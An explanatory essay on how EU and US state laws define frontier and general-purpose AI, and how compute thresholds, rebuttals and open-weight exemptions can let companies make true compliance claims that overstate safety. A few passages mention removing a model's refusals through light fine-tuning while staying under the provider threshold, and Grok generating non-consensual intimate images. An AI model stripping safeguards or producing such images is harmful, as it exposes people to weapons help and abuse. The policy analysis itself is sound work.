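# How legal definitions of frontier and general-purpose AI differ, and how the gaps allow unintended safety-washing

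## Safety-washing, and how a law decides which AI models it covers

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply their strictest rules to a small group of models, but they define that group differently. The European Union's AI Act singles out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while California and New York have laws about "frontier models", and a model may fall under one law and not another. Safety-washing is presenting something as evidence of safety when it does little to reduce the risk in question. A legal definition can produce safety-washing even when no one is dishonest, because a company may truthfully report that it obeys a law, or that the law does not apply to it, while the danger that worried the lawmakers remains.

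Grok-2, a language model that the American company xAI released in 2024, is above the EU's threshold for training compute but below the one used in California and New York. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. xAI could therefore say in the EU that Grok-2 counts as a model with systemic risk and that the company meets the resulting duties (if it does), while saying in California that Grok-2 is not a frontier model and that the state's rules for frontier models do not apply to it. Both statements would be true, but neither would tell a listener whether Grok-2 can do serious damage. The gap does not exempt xAI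 as a whole from the state rules, because Epoch AI estimates that training its next model, Grok 3, took 3.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

### The word and its history

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing". Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a July post on the forum LessWrong. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve belonging to the oil company Chevron, which by Scholl's account spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. Vaintrob (2023) made a similar case that January in *Beware safety-washing*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and listed tactics such as adopting whichever idea of safety is most convenient for the company. The term may be older than both posts, since a reader commenting on *Safetywashing* remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics.

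Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, used the word for a problem in research. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability and training compute, so a developer can pass off a bigger model as a safer one. This usage is narrower because it concerns test scores, and a company can safety-wash under a statute without citing any.

Scholl did not make deception a requirement for safety-washing, although people usually picture it that way. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. On this looser understanding, safety-washing requires a gap between what the audience concludes and what the measure achieves, but nobody has to lie and the measure can do some good.

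### Symbolic compliance

The best account of how such a gap opens without anyone planning it comes from employment law. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) asks why women and minorities remain scarce in senior posts and tend to earn less, even though virtually every American company now has an antidiscrimination policy. Edelman's explanation is that the statute is broad and ambiguous, so managers have to work out how to obey it. They turn to things a company knows how to produce, such as a written policy, a personnel manual or a diversity course. Lawyers on both sides then argue about whether an employer has these things, and judges come to infer fair treatment from their presence without asking whether they work, so that companies in effect supply the content of the law that binds them.

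Edelman called this process legal endogeneity. It produces symbolic compliance, which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, defines in AI as adopting structures, documents or reviews that satisfy a regulator "without materially altering underlying practices or risk outcomes". This doesn't require bad faith, since the manager who drafts the policy may well believe in it.

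Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, applied the argument to financial regulation and drew from Edelman three factors that contribute to the process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for everyone else. AI safety law fits this description fairly well. Phrases like "systemic risk" leave much to interpretation. Lawmakers want to avoid a catastrophe, and until one happens, a company can report that outcome even if it has done nothing to prevent one. On intermediaries, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, concludes that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity, with people inside the companies the first to decide what compliance means.

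Edelman's account explains only part of the problem. A threshold of 10^26 operations is about as clear as a law can be, so managers don't have to interpret it. But an exact rule may measure the wrong thing, or stop measuring the right thing after a few years. A statute can combine this problem with vagueness if it uses an exact number to decide which developers must publish a safety framework (a document saying which risks they test for and what they will do about them) but describes only vaguely what the framework should contain.

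But a document that looks hollow may still reflect real work. The same 2026 review reports that in many studies, expecting regulation was enough to change how companies behaved, before anyone enforced a rule. The antidiscrimination policies that Edelman criticised also represented some progress.

A charge of safety-washing therefore needs a test that could show it to be wrong. An unintended case has three elements: someone claims that a model is safe or compliant, the claim is true or at least arguable under the legal definition, and whatever lies behind the claim does not reduce the risk that the law names. Without such a claim, there is only a gap in coverage, which may be bad policy but is not safety-washing. Grok-2 is an example of such a gap unless xAI makes such a claim about it. If the claim is false, it is ordinary misrepresentation. The third element is the hardest to establish because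 it depends on what would have happened otherwise. It also ties the charge to the risk named in the law rather than the one a critic cares about most, since "safety-washing" could otherwise come to mean any safety work that the critic disagrees with.

### What a definition can measure

These laws deal mainly with foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and other people can adapt it to many jobs. For example, a tutoring service and a coding assistant may run on the same model. Legislators have about six tests for deciding which models to cover, and each test is a proxy for something hard to observe directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, covers most of this material.

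| Test | What it is a proxy for | Earliest point of use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, and through capability, risk | Before training |
| Measured capability | Risk | After training |
| Cost or revenue | Size of the training run; the developer's means to carry out duties | Before training, for cost; at the company's annual accounts, for revenue |
| Manner of release | How many people can reach the model | At release |
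| Type of service | The kind of harm and who is exposed to it | When the service opens |
| Designation by an official | An expert's judgement of risk | Whenever the official acts |

A legislator could define the covered models by risk itself rather than by proxies, but according to *Legal Considerations*, risk is even harder to measure than capability.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the favourite. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips perform on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total of these operations over its training. A developer can estimate the total before it starts, so it learns early whether a law will apply, and an outsider who knows two facts about the model can check the answer with the formula

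C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. Ren and colleagues used this formula where no published figure existed, and it also reproduces an example in the European Commission's guidelines that PPC Land reports in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

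DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, makes a good test of the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3 per cent short of the EU's line. A little over one trillion more tokens would have carried the model across.

This estimate counts only the parameters the model uses on each token. The model is a mixture of experts, so these are a small share of its 1.6 trillion parameters. Counting only active parameters is correct because the thresholds count operations, and an idle parameter performs none. With all 1.6 trillion in the formula, the result would be 3.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold as well. The estimate also leaves out all training after the first phase. After that phase, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding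 and other fields and then combined them in a single model. The estimate is only 3 per cent from a threshold, so the omitted training could decide which side the model is on.

DeepSeek combined its specialists through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The new model gains much of the other's ability for far less compute, so a developer could easily stay below a threshold that counted only the compute spent on distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission therefore counts the compute of the original model as well.

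Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and no accounting rule can fix that. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to lose touch with their purpose, and recent figures support this. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one capability index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 125.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used less than half as much and scores 149.7. Grok 4 scores 147.1, too close to DeepSeek's score to rank the two, though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used fifty times DeepSeek's compute. If these estimates are right, the EU's numerical presumption applies to GPT-4, by far the weakest of the three, but not to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Efficiency has since improved further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor whose base model performs on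 a par with V4-Pro's base model in the company's internal tests, with at most 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. With the same amount of training data, the formula would give it about a third of V4-Pro's compute.

A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. At least 30 models had crossed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and Sexton cites a projection of 357 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar problem with American export controls in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary commercial machines caught up. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

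In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, but the numerical thresholds do not always match that meaning. Sexton's May 2026 list of seven frontier models includes DeepSeek V4, which the formula puts below both thresholds. DeepSeek's own report places the model three to six months behind the state of the art.

### The other tests

Measured capability indicates a model's danger more directly than training compute does. It also stays useful as a criterion for longer, because it still covers models that become capable with less compute. But a developer cannot measure what a model can do until the model exists, which is late for a rule about how to build it, and good benchmarks for general-purpose systems are notoriously difficult to make.

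California's legislature combined a compute threshold with a second test in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. Because a model had to meet only one of these tests, the performance test brought in efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A model now had to meet both tests, so the cost requirement could only exclude models, and it would have excluded more of them as computing became cheaper.

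A revenue floor spares small firms a burden they might not be able to carry, which is a reasonable aim. But revenue describes the company, not the model, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small firm develops it.

An official with the power to designate models can correct for a threshold that no longer identifies the right ones. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a company with a model above it can contest the presumption. Sexton points out that the California and New York laws contain no such explicit power. Discretion makes it less certain which models a law covers, and it helps only if officials use it. In the United States, an agency that redraws a definition without clear permission from Congress also risks a lawsuit, because the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision means courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an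 ambiguous statute.

Tests based on release rest on the assumption that a model does more harm when more people can access it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (Mondaq, *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). Models with open weights are at the other extreme, because their developers have published the trained parameters for anyone to download, whatever the licence terms on use. Developers cannot recall copies once they are in circulation.

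Rules about a type of service, such as a public chatbot, apply to what users interact with. This is usually a system, meaning the model together with its interface, filters and other parts. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent boundary between models and systems. As an example of what can follow, they describe Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed over the personal data used to train the underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. This remedy applied to the service, but the personal data may still have been embedded in the model.

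## The European Union: the 10^25 line and the meaning of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets two levels of duties for providers, the companies or people that put AI models on the EU market under their own names. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. If the model is classed as having "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. Only these additional duties address catastrophes, and they do not apply to models that are not general-purpose.

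### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a company with a mid-sized model could argue at length about what "significant" means.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) later set a numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically need about that much compute for a one-billion-parameter model with plenty of training data. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model of that size would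 have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is a lot for so small a model, and half as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. The Commission had first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that the smallest of its example models, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes both parts of the test, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose because it performs a wide range of tasks well. Most companies can rely on the compute figure to classify their models, but hard cases still depend on the vague definition in Article 3. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can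 give a binding interpretation of that definition, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and announces that it fully complies with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models below the 10^25 line. That can be true if the company has its documentation, copyright policy and data summary in order, but it can still mislead customers. They may conclude that somebody has checked whether the chatbot helps people build weapons, which none of these duties requires. If the company offers its compliance as evidence that the chatbot is safe in this respect, and the chatbot does have dangerous abilities, the case meets all three elements of unintended safety-washing. The same announcement about a model a hundred times smaller would do little harm, since there would be less danger to overlook.

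### The presumption at 10^25

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk. Either it has "high impact capabilities", as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the article adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

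That total covers more than the long first phase of training. It also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model's behaviour), according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the Act's explanatory preamble. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data even if they discarded the data. They may leave out failed experiments, evaluations and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. Their estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent.

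Since fine-tuning counts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro may well be above the threshold. Outsiders can't determine whether it is, and even the company's own figure could leave doubt. An error of 30 per cent either way on the first phase's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP gives a range from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Capabilities and risk

Article 51 applies the systemic-risk label based on a model's capabilities, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities and systemic risk separately. Point 64 of Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental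 rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

The capabilities test doesn't assess whether a model poses a risk of that kind, so a highly capable model gets the label even if it is harmless. If a dangerous model is well behind the leaders, it gets the label only if its training compute triggers the presumption or the Commission designates it.

Taken literally, point 64 would cover very few models. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is a few months behind the state of the art, does not match the most advanced models. The GPT-4 of March 2023 is far weaker, but because of its training compute, the Act presumes that it matches them. The definition moves with the frontier while the compute threshold stays fixed, so each year the presumption becomes less believable for more of the models above the threshold.

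On a strict reading of the definition of systemic risk, a risk can stop being systemic because more models pose it. Suppose that only the two best models in the world can guide a novice through making a pathogen. This risk is systemic because it is specific to the most advanced models. Two years later, dozens of cheap models can do the same. Many more people could now cause a disaster, but on this reading the risk is no longer systemic, because it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. Presumably no legislator wanted this. The European Commission could avoid it by reading "specific to" loosely, as "arising from", or by treating "most advanced" as a fixed level based on the models of a particular date. But in its guidelines the Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, which is closer to the strict reading.

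*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects to tying systemic risk to the frontier. The term comes from finance, where it describes failures that spread from one institution to the next, as in a bank run, and depends more on the connections between banks than on the properties of any single bank. By analogy, a mediocre model could do systemic damage if hundreds of employers used it to screen job applicants and it had the same bias everywhere. The paper would judge systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether the harm is collective, whether it is reversible, and how far failures can cascade.

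This describes systemic risk better than the Act does, but it is much harder to use as a rule for deciding which companies have duties, because a developer can't know before training how many employers will adopt its model. The Act's preamble partly reflects this description. Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact because of its reach. Under Article 51, however, reach matters only if the Commission takes a decision about the particular model.

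The EU can also deal with a harm without settling any of this. In one of their examples, Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to prohibit AI systems that generate such images if that is their purpose, or if it is a foreseeable outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model, and nobody has to decide whether the risk is systemic.

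### Notification, rebuttal and designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the deadline may fall before training ends. If the Commission finds out about a model that the provider didn't report, it may designate it as a model with systemic risk.

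With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The evidence may include benchmark results and scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a model's performance from its size and training compute. A provider that has to make its case before the model exists has little other evidence to offer.

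Both kinds of evidence concern capability, although the provider is supposed to be proving something about risk. The easiest case to make is therefore that the model is no longer near the frontier. If the Commission accepts this, the provider can truthfully announce that the European Commission has found that its model does not present systemic risk. But the finding might rest only on the existence of stronger models elsewhere, and the model would be as dangerous as before. If the provider used the finding as evidence that the model cannot help with a cyberattack, for example, and the model can, this would be unintended safety-washing, because the provider, the Commission and the legislators would all have acted in good faith.

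The Commission can prevent this by insisting on evidence about dangerous abilities and rejecting any argument that contains none. A provider must also notify it again if the facts change materially. Some rebuttals would deserve to succeed, such as one for a model no better than the GPT-4 of 2023, which probably adds little to what anyone can already download.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a successful rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but does not require it to publish the arguments it has accepted. A model whose provider persuaded the Commission would be missing from the list, as would a model that never came near the threshold.

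The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. It must weigh the criteria reproduced on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider that disagrees may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. Designation thus lets the Commission account for factors that training compute doesn't capture, but only for general-purpose models.

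### When someone else modifies the model

Many European companies take an existing model and train it further. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission treats such a company as a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that test is vague, the guidelines add a numerical threshold. The Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

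Grok-2 makes the arithmetic easy. At an estimated 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of its training compute is

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A company that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for further training would stay below that threshold, so the Commission would not presume it to be the provider of a new model. Yet DeepSeek used only slightly more than that for the whole first phase of training V4-Pro. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less compute. By the formula, fine-tuning V4-Pro on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eleven-thousandth of the amount that would trigger the presumption for that model.

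If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took, fixed thresholds apply, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case it takes on all the duties that come with that status. The rule applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, explains that the original developer's later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model.

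A Commission spokesperson defended the high bar in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that businesses making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened". That is reasonable for a firm that teaches a model insurance vocabulary. But compute is a poor guide to what a modification does, because a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. Under the guideline's one-third figure, the company that does this can say that it isn't the provider and that the original developer is responsible for safety. The original developer can say that it released the model with its safeguards in place. If the Commission found the case, it could still reject the modifier's statement, because the one-third figure is only an indication and an increase in systemic risk is enough for a change to count as significant.

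### The argument over ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. It is trained much like a language model, but on proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design vaccines and treatments, but critics fear that someone could use it to design a pathogen that evades them. The family's largest training run took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

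Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 should still have the duties of a systemic-risk model. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They do not say that ESM3 would be enough for an attack. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each one. If a tool doubled the attacker's chances at four steps and left the other three unchanged, the chance of overall success would be sixteen times as high.

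Recital 98 of the Act, they note, suggests that a model has significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of the data. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. The family can generate new proteins, predict their structure and describe their function, which could count as a wide range of distinct tasks. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, so the legislators evidently considered biology. If ESM3 is general-purpose, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute.

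The best reply is that ESM3 is not general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines require a general-purpose model to generate language, or images or video from text, because, the Commission says, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also exclude models of weather patterns or "physical systems" that can do nothing else. Qureshi and colleagues concede that ESM3 does not qualify under the guidelines, and criticise them for excluding it. But the Act's wording does not help their case much either. The definition covers models in general, and compared with a model that writes contracts, translates poetry and fixes software, ESM3 does one kind of thing, even though a biochemist would call folding a protein and annotating one distinct tasks. The Act's mention of biological sequences doesn't change this, because it could equally refer to a language model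 that also reads DNA.

Even if a generous reading of "general-purpose" covered ESM3, the Commission could designate it only if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be among the best protein models, but it isn't clear how anyone would compare its abilities with those of a frontier chatbot.

Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest version, because anyone can download it, and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens. For a model that size, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data, so the larger figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model is also well below 10^23 FLOP and would count as general-purpose only under the exception for small models with unusual breadth. EvolutionaryScale keeps the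 larger versions on its own servers, behind safety filters.

It remains uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues cite work by Peppin and others, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues also admit that their ratings are subjective and that nobody has validated them by measurement. Their chain combines obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step, though these may be the hardest parts.

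Under current law, the reply is stronger than the argument. But it shows only that ESM3 is too narrow to count as general-purpose under the Act, not that it is safe. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of the definition and then revise its guidelines. They also discuss amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it is the more honest solution because nobody would have to pretend that a protein model is general-purpose.

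ESM3 does not meet the first element of safety-washing, because Qureshi and colleagues quote no statement in which EvolutionaryScale presents falling outside the Act as evidence that ESM3 is safe. Without such a statement, ESM3 is an example of a gap in the Act's coverage, perhaps a serious one.

### What a signature on the Code of Practice means

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns them into procedures companies can follow. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

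Signatories have to assess four systemic risks for every such model, however likely they think those risks are: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They also have to look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion in doing so. The list removes some of the vagueness of point 65 of Article 3, but it leaves out large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental effects, the three examples on which Hacker and colleagues test their framework. A company can therefore do all the mandatory work without studying any of those three.

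When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

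Signing the Code is voluntary and has less legal effect than a press release may suggest. A signatory may use the Code to show how it meets its duties under the Act, but may not claim that it complies because it has signed. A company that follows a harmonised standard, another instrument of EU law, is presumed to conform, and the authorities have to show that something is wrong. The preamble to the 2026 European Union regulation states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the practical benefits of signing are greater trust from the Commission and possibly lower fines. A company that signs only some chapters can't use the Code for the rest, so xAI has to show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties but has to explain on its own how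 it fulfils them, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code, and should expect more questions.

A company that tells the public "we have signed the Code of Practice" makes a true statement that most listeners will take as a sign of safety. Whether this is safety-washing depends on what the company then does. Under the Code, each signatory sets out in its safety framework how much risk it will accept, so companies supply much of the content of the rule, as Edelman describes. A company with lax limits could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. But if the Code leads a company to run a weapons evaluation it would otherwise have skipped, and to fix what it finds, the charge of safety-washing fails, even if the company boasts about its signature.

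Hacker and colleagues report that earlier critics called the systemic-risk rules "risk theatre", meaning that they appear to impose strong control while nobody has settled which risks count. That criticism fits a signature alone better than it fits a signature backed by work that someone can check.

### The rules since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had its full powers. It can demand information, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. Businesses that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if they think the provider has broken the rules, through the channel described on its page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

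The Digital Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, though it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It amended Article 56 to remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, and to require the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. The office will therefore usually supervise both a chatbot and its underlying model, which should make it harder for a company to fix one and not the other.

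The threshold in the official text is still 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026. Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and Hacker and colleagues describe the figure as already under scrutiny. The Commission could change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. In August 2026, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still listed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines as the only ones on the scope of the rules for general-purpose models. The language requirement that keeps ESM3 outside those rules was therefore still in place, and Qureshi and colleagues write that the Commission could designate ESM3.

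Despite its flaws, the systemic-risk classification has consequences that few other classifications have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. It found a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models only in the EU. A provider that admits to systemic risk there takes on real work, which is a reason to take the admission seriously but also gives companies a reason to avoid it.

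A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act for that model. This later deadline applies to GPT-4 and Grok-2, both of which are above 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates. Until then, OpenAI and xAI can truthfully say that they have missed no deadline under the Act for these models, whether or not they have begun to assess the risks.

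## Open-weight models: what each set of rules exempts

xAI published Grok-2's weights in August 2025, so by the deadline of August 2027 anyone will have been able to download the model for nearly two years. If xAI waits until then to assess the risks, it can do nothing about the copies in circulation. Every open-weight model poses this problem, yet the EU gives many of them lighter duties than closed models, and American state laws do not distinguish between the two.

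A model with open weights is not necessarily open source. The published parameters let people run the model on their own hardware and train it further, but not see what data it learned from. The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and share a program's code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI in 2024. The AI definition also requires a detailed description of the training data, which few leading developers provide.

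The EU's exemption falls between these two ideas. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider qualifies if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use, but it does not have to publish the training data. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls this definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

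### The EU's conditions

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission (2025) interprets this strictly in its guidelines. A provider may ask for credit or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. But it loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, prohibits redistribution, or requires companies with many users to get an extra licence.

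The provider also must not make money from access to the model. Offering the model free to academics while charging businesses counts as monetisation, and so does hosting it only on a website that carries paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. Selling optional support is allowed.

A provider that meets these conditions escapes three duties, as long as its model does not have systemic risk.

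| Duty | Not exempt, no systemic risk | Exempt open-source model | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, including test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
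| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by treating an open release as a form of transparency. Published weights reveal little about training data or copyright, so the duties on both remain. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse them from the rules, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. This is sensible, since publishing a model's parameters does not prevent people from using it to help build a weapon.

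The exemption removes the provider's duty to keep a record of whatever tests it ran. Below the systemic-risk level, providers have no duty to test for such dangers in the first place. The public information about the model must cover its capabilities and limitations, but a provider could probably meet this requirement with a page of benchmark scores and a warning that the model makes mistakes.

The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, such as a chatbot whose creator releases the whole application. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the exceptions to this exemption: high-risk systems, prohibited practices, and the transparency duties in Article 50. The creator of an open-source chatbot must therefore still make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

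### Llama and the charge of open-washing

Meta helped to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* recounts. Meta has long called the Llama models open source. The 2025 licence for Llama 4 lets most people use, modify and share the model free of charge, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a licence, which it may refuse. The Commission's guidelines list exactly this kind of restriction as disqualifying, and make no exception for thresholds that few companies reach.

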